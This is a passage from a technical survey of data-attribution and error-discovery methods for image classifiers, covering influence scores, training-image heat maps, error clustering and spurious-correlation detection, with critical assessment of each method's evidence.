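Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, look for more individual explanations by comparing the pictures themselves. Their method, HD-Explain, describes each image by a list s. This contains the log-probabilities of all the classes, and the gradient of the log-probability of the image's label with respect to its pixels. (For the test image, the method uses the predicted label.) The score for two images a and b is

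k(a, b) × (s_a · s_b) + three terms based on the derivatives of k

where k is close to one if the pictures and labels nearly match and falls towards zero as they differ. The full expression comes from a statistical measure of how badly a dataset fits a model, which averages this score over all pairs of examples. The method needs no gradients with respect to the parameters, so what it stores for each training image depends on the size of the picture and not on the size of the network.

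To test HD-Explain, Sarvmaili and colleagues added slight noise to training images and checked whether it and other methods found the originals. HD-Explain succeeded more than 80% of the time. Influence functions, representer points and a version of TracIn, all restricted to the final layer, succeeded at most 10% of the time. Only 10–50% of the images in those three methods' explanations were distinct, which confirms that the methods reuse the same images.

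The test favours HD-Explain, though. Comparing pixels would also find the original of a slightly noisy copy, and finding the original doesn't show that it affected the prediction. HD-Explain did worse when the images were flipped horizontally instead, while a variant that uses learned features was less affected. The top-ranked images also tended to share the test image's colours, background and object position. Full HD-Explain was almost useless for finding wrong labels, but the variant did better at this than the other final-layer methods.

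In one example from the HD-Explain paper, a network misclassified a picture of a bird with low confidence. HD-Explain returned a training image from outside the predicted class, which the paper presents as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. This mismatch could be a useful warning, but it doesn't explain why the network made the error.

### Letting the examples decide

All of these methods estimate how training images affected a network that no longer uses them. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease instead keep the network's learned features but replace its final layer with a simple classifier that uses the training examples directly for each prediction. With k nearest neighbours, for example, the k closest training examples vote on the label. If the label is wrong, the examples that voted for it explain the error exactly.

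Su and colleagues tested this on language models, so the results may not carry over to images. With nearest neighbours, accuracy changed by less than 1% on two tasks, detecting toxic text and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For every test example, they also found a set of training examples whose removal changed the answer. The median size of these sets was 211 for the first task and 77.5 for the second, which has more than half a million training examples. Grouping the training examples into a few clusters also gave fairly accurate predictions, but changing an answer in the first task then required removing 6,377 examples, most of its training set.

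These removals leave the features unchanged. The original network learned its features from the removed examples too, so retraining the whole network without them could give a different answer. The explanation also applies only to the new classifier. Su and colleagues say that it doesn't imitate the network it replaces, and the two can disagree on the errors that someone wants explained. For example, if the nine nearest neighbours voted on the cow on sand, all nine would be cows on sand and the answer would be "cow".

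## Locating the responsible region inside a training image

The methods in the last two sections score whole training images, so even a correct ranking doesn't show which part of an image mattered. A saliency map marks parts of the image being classified but doesn't link them to the training data. In an example by Bacha and George, it marks a zebra's stripes but doesn't show where the network learned about stripes.

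Training feature attribution applies a saliency method to the influence score instead of the class score and computes the map on the training image.

### Differentiating the influence score

The method first scores each training image z by the cosine between two loss gradients, where g_z is the gradient for z and g_test the gradient for the test image with its correct label:

S = (g_z · g_test) / (length of g_z × length of g_test)

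This score, called gradient cosine similarity, runs from −1 to 1. If it is positive, a small training step on z would also lower the loss on the test image, so z is helpful. The map of z is then

map = gradient of S with respect to the pixels of z

The map shows how much S would change if a pixel of the training image changed slightly while its label and the network's parameters stayed the same. Like other gradient maps, it is noisy, so Bacha and George apply SmoothGrad, typically with about 50 copies of the training image.

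The attack by Koh and Liang, described earlier, used the same kind of derivative. Its success is good evidence that such derivatives can capture real effects. But the changes to the training images were invisible, so the pixels that matter most don't have to form a recognisable region.

Bacha and George prefer the cosine to influence functions because it needs no inverse Hessian and did best in tests by Hanawa and colleagues. When Bacha and George tried influence functions, the top-ranked images were often outliers.

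The plain dot product of the two gradients takes as little compute as their cosine, but its top training image belonged to the predicted class only 70% of the time, far less often than the cosine's. Hanawa and colleagues also merged the classes of each dataset at random into two groups, trained on those, and checked whether the top training image came from the same original class as the test image. The original classes matched 75% of the time for the cosine, 40% for the dot product and 31% for influence functions. The dot product and influence functions repeatedly ranked highest the few training images with very large gradients, which the cosine avoids by dividing by the gradient's length.

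Some of the cosine's success follows from its formula. For a linear classifier, it equals the cosine of the two images' features times the cosine of their errors, where an image's error is its list of class probabilities with one subtracted from the entry for its label. The second cosine can't be negative if the labels are the same, which gives images of the right class an advantage.

The division also has the drawback that an image the network already fits almost perfectly can rank first, even though its gradient is tiny and training on it again would hardly change anything. Bacha and George show that the cosine ranks images much as RelatIF does with very heavy damping. Like RelatIF, it can therefore give a low rank to mislabelled images that caused an error.

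### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient map can mark the wrong part of a training image even when the ranking is right. The cow-and-camel model was trained on images whose background matches the label 90% of the time. In this model, the misclassified cow on sand and a training image of a cow on grass have a gradient cosine of −0.6, so the training image is harmful. The grass contributes −0.8 and the cow's shape contributes +0.2, so the grass is responsible.

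The gradient of the cosine, however, is 0.64 for shape and −0.32 for background, so a map based on the gradient's size would mark the cow twice as strongly as the grass. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and larger changes behave differently. Replacing the grass with sand would raise the cosine from −0.6 to 1, while giving the animal a camel's shape and keeping the label "cow" would lower it to −1.

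The numbers depend on the scale of the two features, and pixels all share one scale, so real maps may be more accurate than this. But sensitivity still differs from contribution. When Bacha and George analyze the two-feature example x₁ + x₂, they split the prediction between the features according to their contributions, which gives the right answer, but their method for real networks uses only the gradient.

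*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) traces contributions instead. It replaces the network's final layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained so that, as far as possible, each image's correct class scores at least 1 higher than every other class. As with representer points, each class score is then a sum of contributions from the training images. But a training image whose correct class leads by more than 1 has a weight of exactly zero, so many images drop out of the explanation. Layer-wise relevance propagation then divides each contribution among the units of the layer below, and so on down to the pixels, keeping the total roughly constant. Doing this once for the training image and once for the test image gives a heat map for each.

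We can do the same with the representer formula for the cow-and-camel model, which has a single layer. A cow on grass contributes −0.00073 to the score of the cow on sand, made up of +0.00024 from its shape and −0.00097 from its background.

One test on animal photographs measured how well each method found training images with a misleading shortcut. The ranking by Yolcu and colleagues got a perfect score, representer points scored 0.2, and every other method, including gradient cosine similarity, failed almost completely. Cosine similarity did find the red square in the earlier sheep experiment, but it may not work for other shortcuts.

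This test covers only the ranking of training images, and the evidence for the heat maps comes mainly from case studies. Dropping images that the model fits well could also remove the ones that form a misleading pattern, and the method found shortcuts better when it kept more images.

### Testing the maps on CIFAR-10

Bacha and George tested whether their maps find the pixels that matter. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each of 50 random test images, they selected the 20 images from the held-out 10% with the highest gradient cosine, which gave 1,000 pairs. In each selected image, they kept only the top-scoring pixels and replaced the others with the dataset's average colour. They then took one training step on the altered image and measured the change in loss on the test image. They repeated this with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

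| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, random pixels | Change in test loss, top pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
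| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The top pixels did better than random ones at every setting below 100%, with the largest advantage at 20%. At 70% the advantage was no longer statistically significant, as expected when the two sets mostly overlap.

The maps therefore contain some information about which pixels matter, but it is hard to say how much. At 20%, about half of the advantage comes from the random pixels raising the loss. Scattered pixels break up every shape in a picture, so a randomly placed block of pixels would have been a tougher comparison. Oddly, the top 10% also lowered the loss twice as much as the top 20%. The 1,000 pairs involve only 50 test images, so they aren't independent and the true intervals are probably wider.

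The network had never trained on the masked images, so the experiment measures what one more training step would do and gives little evidence about what caused the network's existing behaviour. The experiment also used only helpful images, while someone explaining an error is usually more interested in harmful ones.

In the experiment described earlier, the cause of the errors is known: patches on training images of dogs made the network label patched ships "dog". Bacha and George tested 17 different shares of patched dogs. At each share, they took five patched ships and mapped the ten most harmful training images for each ship. As the share rose, more of the top 10% of pixels in these maps fell inside the patch. The maps therefore point to the known cause, although a coloured square that is always in the same corner is easy to locate.

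### A sheep labelled as a dog

To explain a real error, Bacha and George rank the training images by cosine and look at those with the lowest scores, which are the most harmful. These images often have the label the network wrongly predicted.

In one example, a network labelled a sheep "dog". The two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian that looks a bit like the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep together. In the second image, the map mainly marks the dog.

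The map helps distinguish between two ways the picture could have caused the error. If the picture were labeled "dog" and the map had marked the sheep, the likely cause would be an incomplete label that taught the network to treat sheep as evidence for "dog". Since the map marks the dog, the network probably represents this dog and the test sheep similarly. The first problem calls for better labels, and the second for more varied pictures or better features.

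Bacha and George didn't retrain the network without the two pictures, or with the dogs masked, so we don't know whether either change would have corrected the error.

The map of a training image depends on the test image. For a training image that showed a person and a dog, the map marked the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. But ordinary saliency maps of the training image for those two classes might look much like these, so this doesn't show that the map depends on the details of a particular test image.

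### Matching parts of images

*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) proposes two algorithms that start from the test image instead. They find the part that matters most for the prediction, then look for the most similar part in the training images.

The first is for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer describes each cell of a coarse grid over the picture with a list of numbers. A saliency method picks the most important cell of the test image. The algorithm then retrieves the 50 training images whose learned features are closest to those of the test image, and searches all their cells for the one that minimises

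distance between the test cell's numbers and the training cell's numbers

subject to

saliency of the training cell > (highest saliency in that training image) / α

The condition requires the matched part to matter to the classification of its own image. Without it, the algorithm could match two patches of sky that affected neither classification. Kenny and colleagues recommend α = 5, which admits cells whose saliency is more than a fifth of the highest.

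The second algorithm also works for vision transformers and most other networks. It divides pictures into superpixels, irregular regions of similar pixels. To describe a region, it hides the rest of the picture, enlarges the region to full size and runs it through the network. The search is otherwise the same, but finding ten neighbours takes about 60 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the first algorithm.

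Either algorithm can match several parts of one test image to parts of training images. When a network misclassified a leopard as a cheetah, the first algorithm matched three parts of the leopard, including its spots, to similar parts of cheetahs in the training images. When a network misclassified a zebra as a fence, the second algorithm matched the blue background and the grass, rather than the stripes, to the same things in training images of fences. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to associate such backgrounds with fences.

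They also tested whether the regions that pass the saliency condition matter for training. They masked these regions in the training images, fine-tuned the networks on the result for 2,500 steps, and measured accuracy on test images. With the superpixel method and the loosest condition, accuracy on a dataset of bird species fell to 45.86%, compared with 61.55% when they masked random regions. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller (65.68% compared with 68.41%), although the superpixel masks covered about two thirds of the average image. CAM, a simpler relative of the saliency method Grad-CAM, did best at finding the regions that mattered, so they used it in their user study.

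Kenny and colleagues advise some caution about these results. The test masked the important regions of all the training images together, so it supports the saliency condition but can't confirm individual matches, for example that the grass behind one fence had anything to do with the zebra.

### An effect on the loss or a resemblance

The algorithm finds two image parts that the network represents similarly, each of which matters for the classification of its own image. Kenny and colleagues describe the matched part as the place where the network learned the feature, but the algorithm doesn't establish this. As with nearest neighbours in general, an image that the network had never trained on could match just as well. The search also returns the closest eligible part even if it isn't very close.

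If the gradients used in training feature attribution are right, a training step on the marked pixels changes the test loss. The CIFAR-10 experiment supports this on average. But the change comes from one step on the finished network, and it can differ from the effect of including the image in the training set from the start.

Part matching starts from something visible in the test image, so it could not have found the missing red square, but a gradient cosine can depend on something that only the training image contains.

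Part matching is easier to check by eye because it shows two small regions side by side. For the leopard, the resemblance may be most of the explanation, since the network apparently represents the spots of leopards and cheetahs in nearly the same way. The explanation for the zebra, however, depends on a correlation in the training set, which one matching background doesn't establish. It would help to count how many training images of fences and of zebras have grass and a blue background.

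### Patches and phrases in vision-language models

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. Training examples for these models contain an image and text, so the paper's method, MOSAIC, locates an example's influence in patches of the image and phrases of the text.

It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. MOSAIC uses 8,192 features, at most 128 of which are active at any patch or word. Extra terms in its training encourage each feature to stay within a compact region of the picture, and to respond to the words that describe that region. MOSAIC then estimates the influence of each training example with EK-FAC, and divides it among the features at each position:

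contribution of a feature at a patch = activation of the feature × change in influence per unit of activation

Multiplying by the activation makes this an estimate of contribution, which avoids the problem with the grass and the cow. Summing the contributions over the features gives a map of the training image.

The extra training terms made the features more local. In one model, a typical feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder was active on 69% of a picture's patches on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. MOSAIC reduced this to 12%. The features that MOSAIC ranks as influential also affect the answers. When Yao and colleagues removed the top 256 of them from another model, 38.3% of its answers to GQA questions changed, compared with 8.3% when they removed the 256 most active features. Keeping only the top 64 preserved 75% of the answers, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most active.

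These experiments changed the trained model, not its training data. They show that the model uses the features, but they don't show that its predictions would have been different if it had been trained without the examples that MOSAIC identifies.

Locating the influence in a training example's text can explain why the example ranks highly when its label doesn't. For one answer about edema in a chest X-ray, the most influential training example was a question about a different finding, consolidation, but its accompanying report described congestion in the lungs' blood vessels, which is closely related to edema.

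Yao and colleagues give only one example of a wrong answer, which they compare with the same model's correct answer to another GQA question. For the correct answer, the influential training examples and features matched the relevant part of the picture. For the wrong one, they matched something else that was prominent in the picture and fitted the mistaken answer. This suggests how MOSAIC could be used to diagnose errors, but the researchers didn't measure how often it identifies the cause of one, and they leave a more thorough comparison with retraining to future work. Both models they tested have only about two billion parameters, already close to the limit of what the method could handle on their single graphics processor.

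## Finding patterns in the dataset behind many errors

To get a dataset-level explanation from a list of influential training images, someone still has to work out what the images have in common. For the misclassified antelopes, Yeh and colleagues looked at four photographs and noticed that each had the label of another animal in the picture. But any handful of photographs has many things in common, most of them unrelated to the error.

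A ranked list of training images also can't include a kind of image that the training set lacks. Suppose the cow-and-camel model has trained on 1,000 images in which every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, and it labels a cow on sand a camel. All the training images have the same gradient in this example, so they all get the same influence score for the error, and ranking them is useless. The model makes the error because the training set has no cows on sand, which is a property of the whole set.

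Such a pattern should affect many test images, so most methods for finding one start from many predictions at once. (The term "dataset-level explanation" has other uses. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, use it for summaries of a model's behaviour across many images, such as how often heat maps mark the animal instead of the background.)

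### Errors with the same cause

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test images by which training images affect them. Their definition is that two errors have the same cause if every training image has about the same influence on both. Comparing full lists of influence scores would be slow, since each list is as long as the training set, so they use a shortcut. Apart from the constant 1/n, the influence of a training image on a test image is g_test · H⁻¹ · g_z. Let H^(−1/2) be the matrix that gives H⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. The influence embedding of an image with loss gradient g is

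μ = H^(−1/2) · g

The influence of a training image on a test image is now the dot product of their embeddings, μ_test · μ_z. If two test images have nearly the same embedding, any training image has nearly the same influence on both.

In practice, an approximation of the Hessian shortens each embedding to about 100 numbers. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups test images with similar embeddings. A variant keeps splitting the groups until it finds ones that meet a rule, such as at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy. To explain an error group, the method adds up its members' embeddings and finds the training images most harmful to the group as a whole. Wang and colleagues call these images the group's opponents.

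In the cow-and-camel model with 90% matching backgrounds, a misclassified cow on sand and a misclassified camel on grass have the same gradient and therefore the same embedding. The method correctly groups them together, even though all their features are opposite, because the same pattern caused both errors. Grouping by learned features would instead put the cow on sand with the correctly classified camels on sand.

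The difference is smaller in many real networks. If we use only the final layer, ignore the Hessian and define an image's error as in the previous section, the similarity of two embeddings is

(dot product of the two images' errors) × (dot product of their learned features)

When the features can't be negative, a cow mistaken for a camel and a camel mistaken for a cow have a similarity of zero or less, so the method tends to put them in different groups. Each group then mostly contains images that have similar features and that the network misclassifies in the same way.

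### Grouping by cause compared with grouping by appearance

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups errors by appearance. It represents each test image with an embedding from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and looks for groups of similar images that also share a label and a prediction. Because CLIP can compare images with text, Domino can also describe a group in words. But the embeddings don't depend on the classifier or its training data, so a group shows what kind of image the classifier gets wrong without linking the errors to any training images.

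Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted causes of error. The score is the share of the top ten images in a discovered group that belong to the planted one:

| Planted cause | Natural images: Domino | Natural images: influence embeddings | Medical images: Domino | Medical images: influence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of one kind | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
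| Spurious correlation | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Influence embeddings did better in every row, most clearly when the training set had too few examples of one kind. So a gap in the training set can be detected from the errors it causes, even though the missing images can't appear in any ranking. The scores are still modest. At 0.55, four or five of the first ten images a person would look at don't belong to the planted group.

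On a second benchmark, with simple synthetic pictures, influence embeddings found 91% of the planted weaknesses and Domino found 64%. But 15% of the findings from influence embeddings were false, compared with 7% for Domino. PlaneSpot, which groups images by the classifier's own final-layer features and confidence, found 85% of the weaknesses, and 7% of its findings were false.

Neither benchmark tests whether the opponents reveal the cause. Wang and colleagues examine this through case studies. They applied the method to 5,000 ImageNet test images and a network with 69% accuracy, and found 25 error groups containing 954 images in total. In one group, the network often labelled sidewinders "horned viper", and the strongest opponents were training images of horned vipers. This explanation is plausible but not very informative, since a reader could have guessed it from the labels.

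Another group combined vine snakes and analog clocks. Its strongest opponents included a barometer, a gong and odometers. Wang and colleagues noticed that all of them contained something like a clock hand, which the network apparently confuses with a snake. The grouping is useful because people would be unlikely to put these errors together themselves. However, the clock-hand explanation is their interpretation of four pictures, and they did not test it by masking the hands or retraining.

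They also planted a cause of errors in a medical dataset. In three runs, they put a hospital tag, a stripe or a background blur on all training X-rays of hands from people in mid-puberty, and did not change the test X-rays. Each time, the worst error group consisted of mid-puberty X-rays, and about 80% of its opponents had the planted signal.

Every mid-puberty training X-ray had the signal, so the opponents with the signal in that figure are simply those with the mid-puberty label. Their label is still a useful clue. One would expect opponents to come from the class that the model wrongly predicts, like the horned vipers, and training images with the correct label to mostly help. If images with the correct label are harmful, as cows on grass are when the test image shows a cow on sand, the model has probably learned to recognise the class by something that the test images lack.

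### Rules that say where a model fails

*PALM* (Krishnan and Wu, 2017) divides up the training set instead of the errors. It trains several sub-models to imitate the original model. The sub-models start out random, and each training example most influences the sub-model that best predicts the original model's output for it. After many rounds of updates, each sub-model specialises in part of the data. A decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, then learns to predict which sub-model handles each example, using only features that people can understand, such as the size of an insurance claim. When the original model makes an error, the rules identify one sub-model and the training examples it covers.

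Krishnan and Wu tested whether an error depends on training examples outside the selected part of the dataset. For ten errors, they repeatedly flipped a quarter of the labels outside that part and retrained the model. The prediction changed in about 25% of trials when they selected the part at random, in at most 5% when they used nearest neighbours or clusters, and in at most 1% when they used PALM. The part PALM selects therefore contains nearly everything the error depends on.

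Errors were also concentrated in a few sub-models. Of ten sub-models, one accounted for 70% of the errors on film descriptions, and two accounted for 78% on a dataset of payments to medical researchers. But a sub-model that handles most of the data would also account for most of the errors, so these percentages mean little without knowing how much data each sub-model handled.

PALM is hard to apply to images because pixels aren't usable features for its rules. It might work with information about each image, such as the camera or location, but Krishnan and Wu tested it only on text and tables.

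Barlow, a method by Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, gets its features from a second network. This network has been through adversarial training, which makes it less sensitive to small changes in the pixels that are designed to cause errors. Its learned features are easier to visualise than those of an ordinary network, so people have a better chance of recognising what they stand for. Barlow works on one class at a time:

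1. It computes the second network's features for all images with a given label, or all images that received a given prediction.
2. It keeps the 20 features that tell most about whether the original network got an image wrong.
3. It fits a small decision tree that predicts the errors from these features.
4. It shows a person the pictures that most activate the chosen feature, heat maps of where the feature is active, and versions of the pictures altered to strengthen it.

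Singla, Nushi and colleagues applied Barlow to a ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet. They used the training images because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with only 50 validation images. The network misclassified 31% of purses overall, but 42% of those that scored low on a feature that seems to detect buckles. For monasteries, the error rate was 25 percentage points higher than the class average when a feature for greenery was weak. Barlow can therefore identify something the misclassified images lack, which a saliency map of one of those images can hardly show.

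The low-scoring purses account for 64% of the errors on purses, which means they make up about 47% of all purses in the training set. Purses without a visible buckle are therefore already common, so adding more may not help much. The paper's other proposal, masking the buckles during training, might work better.

Another result seems to conflict with the paper's interpretation. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 21% of the time overall but 32% of the time when a feature for dog collars was weak. Singla, Nushi and colleagues describe this as a spurious correlation between ridgebacks and collars. But a network that relied too much on collars should wrongly predict "ridgeback" for other pictures with collars, so its ridgeback predictions should be wrong more often when a collar is present. These figures fit better with a network that gives collars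 too little weight, although other differences between the pictures could also explain them.

Barlow finds features that correlate with errors, but the original network may not use them. Singla, Nushi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest causal tests as future work. In a study with 14 machine learning practitioners, ten could describe the features behind the errors in both of the classes they examined, and the other four could do so for one class. On the second benchmark described above, Barlow found only 43% of the planted weaknesses, though it also had the lowest false discovery rate, at 3%.

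### Grouping heat maps

A classifier can give correct answers for a bad reason, and methods that use only errors will miss this until the errors appear. SpRAy, the method in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), uses both correct and incorrect predictions. It makes a heat map for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation, then uses spectral clustering to group similar maps. The clustering calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the similarities between the maps, and large gaps between these numbers suggest distinct groups. A person then only has to look at a few maps from each group.

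SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, when it was applied to an older type of classifier that does not use a neural network. In one group, the maps marked the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other objects related to riding. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, the maps marked a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed before that the tags appeared mainly on horse pictures.

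Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by changing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

SpRAy also revealed a problem in a deep neural network that had not used the tags. The software padded pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, so the network did depend on the padding.

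This dataset-level explanation comes from input-level explanations, and it works because the feature is present in the pictures. SpRAy would probably find a group of maps that mark the corner in the training sheep with a red square there. It would find no such group in the misclassified test sheep, which have no square. A pattern that covers the whole picture, such as image compression, might not produce a distinct group either.

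### Explanations in words

Even a good group of images leaves a person to name what they share. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, have a program choose the words. They first fit a simple formula that translates the classifier's learned features into CLIP's description of the same image. Language models then suggest 130 phrases that might be relevant to the prediction. For each phrase, the method finds the direction in the learned features that would make the image match the phrase better, and calculates

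score of a phrase = (gradient of the class score) · (direction for that phrase)

The method gives the phrases with the highest scores as its explanation. When a classifier labelled a jay "little blue heron", two earlier methods returned vague phrases such as "bird in motion", while this method returned "wetland habitat". Yamauchi and colleagues then looked at the training images of little blue herons and saw that most showed birds in wetlands. They conclude that the classifier had learned a spurious correlation between herons and wetlands.

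The words come from the classifier, and the link to the training data comes from people looking at pictures. The two fit together well, but the score measures sensitivity, like the gradient maps in the previous section. It shows that making the features more like "wetland habitat" would raise the score for "heron", but not how much the background in this picture contributed. Replacing the jay's background would test that. The sensitivity score also doesn't explain why the classifier chose "heron" over "jay" or over other birds that live in wetlands. Counting how many training images of several bird species show wetlands would help explain that choice.

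Yamauchi and colleagues report that, for 100 misclassified images from each of five networks, almost all of the top three phrases pointed in a direction that raised the predicted class's score. But the method chooses phrases by this measure, so it was bound to do well on it. The language models also limit what the method can find, since they are unlikely to suggest a hospital tag or blue padding.

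*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses even less information. Its method relies only on the probabilities that the classifier returns, without access to the training data, parameters or learned features. An image generator turns a short text prompt into a picture, which is given to the classifier. One language model then suggests how to change the prompt to raise the probability of the class, and another rewrites it. The method repeats this many times, recording the most successful prompts and words, and the best words become the description of the class.

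With UNBOX, an auditor can find signs that a classifier associates waterbirds with lakes, even if it is a commercial system whose training data is secret. Carnemolla and colleagues report that UNBOX is competitive with methods that have access to the model's internals. Its descriptions are at most hypotheses about the training data, because different training sets can produce the same classifier, as with the cow-and-camel model. The paper's claim that they reveal the training distribution is therefore too strong. The image generator has also learned its own correlations. If it always draws ducks on water, the word "duck" may get a high probability partly because of the water, and an auditor can't tell this from the word list.

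### Naming what the training set lacks

Finding out which images are missing from a training set requires something to compare it with. In *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) explain how two datasets differ by showing typical examples, called prototypes. One of their methods learns prototypes from the first dataset and measures what share of each dataset is close to each prototype. If a prototype is close to a large share of the first dataset but a small share of the second, the second is short of that kind of image.

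For pictures, they mainly train a network instead to tell which of the two datasets an image comes from. The network must base its answer on similarity to a small number of prototypes from each, so the prototypes should show what is distinctive about each dataset.

In one case study, Babbar and colleagues compared two sets of about 49,000 mammograms. Each contained the same number of images of medium-density breast tissue, but the rest showed dense tissue in one set and less dense tissue in the other. Four prototypes per set made the difference in density easy to see and also suggested that less dense breasts tend to be larger. The result was the same for five resampled versions of the data. In another study, one dataset contained 30 kinds of office objects and the other 35 kinds of household objects. The method learned 200 prototypes for each dataset, which covered every kind of office object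 and all but one kind of household object.

In both studies, the researchers created the difference themselves, so they knew what to look for. Babbar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to evaluate such explanations. They also warn that the prototypes may not cover every difference, and that some groups combined different objects drawn in the same style, which leaves the difference open to interpretation.

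For the sheep on a leash, one could compare the training pictures of sheep with those that users have submitted. If many of the submitted sheep are on leashes, a prototype might show one, and this would directly show what kind of image is missing from the training data. But the comparison doesn't involve the classifier, so it would also find differences that cause no errors, such as coloured ear tags. Someone would still have to check whether the classifier does worse on sheep with leashes, and retraining it with such pictures would be the most direct way to confirm the cause.

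### Correlations that nobody suspects

Someone who already suspects the hospital tag can test for it in several ways. Detecting the problem is harder when nobody suspects the tag and the available X-rays don't have one. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that none of the explanations they tested, including influence rankings, was reliable in this case.

Their test of the rankings was fairly narrow. For each test image, they measured how many of the top-ranked training images came from its own class, and checked whether the result differed between a normal model and a biased one. But this measure ignores what the images look like. If one model's list contained only X-rays with tags and the other's only X-rays without, the measure could be the same for both, although a person might notice the difference at once. When the test image contained the signal, more of the biased model's top-ranked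 images did too. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise checking a suspected signal with a test image that has it.

Their user study is better evidence about what people notice. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that classifies dog breeds. The scale went from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had been told about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

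| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Biased model, not told | Normal model, told | Biased model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who saw influential training images rated the biased model lower than those who saw no explanation, but they rated the normal model just as low. The images seem to have made them more cautious in general without helping them tell the two models apart. Saliency maps and concept scores did lower the biased model's rating relative to the normal one's, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who saw concept scores and already knew about the signals clearly rejected the biased model. Concept scores show how strongly a class depends on concepts chosen in advance, so they can reveal a signal only if it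 is among those concepts.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a model's bias even if people can't see it. They trained 100 biased and 100 normal models on simple synthetic shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the spurious signal. They then trained a separate program to detect from a single explanation whether the model was biased, and tested it on models it had not seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

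With influential training images from TracIn, the program was right 80–89% of the time on one dataset and 68–87% on the other. With heat maps, it was right 72–83% of the time on the first dataset and 99–100% on the second. It did better than chance even when the test image came from an unrelated class and didn't contain the signal. In some of these cases, the heat maps had no visible sign of the problem.

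So explanations can contain evidence of a correlation that people would miss. But the program had learned from 70 biased and 70 normal models with the same signal, so somebody already knew about the signal and had created many examples of it. This doesn't help a developer who has one model and doesn't suspect a signal, unless a program trained on some signals can recognise others, which these results don't establish. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that research should look for ways to extract the hidden information.

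The X-ray experiment by Wang and colleagues is the most direct answer among the later methods. It used the same three kinds of signal as Adebayo and colleagues, including the blur. Without any information about these signals, the method found the affected error group each time, and most of the training images it returned contained the signal. Its advantage is that it looks for a cause shared by many errors, whereas participants in the user study had to judge the model from explanations of individual predictions.

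The method needs those errors to work. If the test X-rays came from the same hospital and had the same tags, the model would classify them correctly and there would be no error group to explain, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. Heat-map grouping can work in that situation, and it found the blue padding, which no one had suspected, but the signal has to be visible in the maps.

Someone also has to recognise the signal in the images the method returns. A hospital tag that appears on 80% of the opponents should be easy to notice. A slightly blurred background is much harder to notice, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people could see it. Comparing the X-rays with a set from another hospital might make the signal more obvious, but there is no direct evidence for this yet. In the mammogram study, Babbar and colleagues removed all clinical markers before comparing the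 two datasets.

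## Testing the explanation by retraining on changed data

An explanation that attributes an error to particular training data implies that changing those data would prevent the error. If photographs of dogs on leashes made a network label a sheep "dog", a network trained without them should recognise the sheep. The direct test is to remove the photographs, retrain, and see whether the error goes away. A control run that removes the same number of randomly chosen images shows whether any removal of that size would have had the same effect.

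The training set can change in four ways: someone can add images, relabel them, mask part of them or remove them. The cow-and-camel model is small enough to try all four. It trains on 1,000 images, 90% of which have a matching background, and gives the cow on sand a score of −0.10, which means "camel". The explanation to test is that the matching backgrounds caused this. The table shows how many images have to change before the answer becomes "cow", and the score when the same change affects that many random images instead. (The total penalty on the weights stays fixed, and masking sets the background to 0, halfway between grass and sand.)

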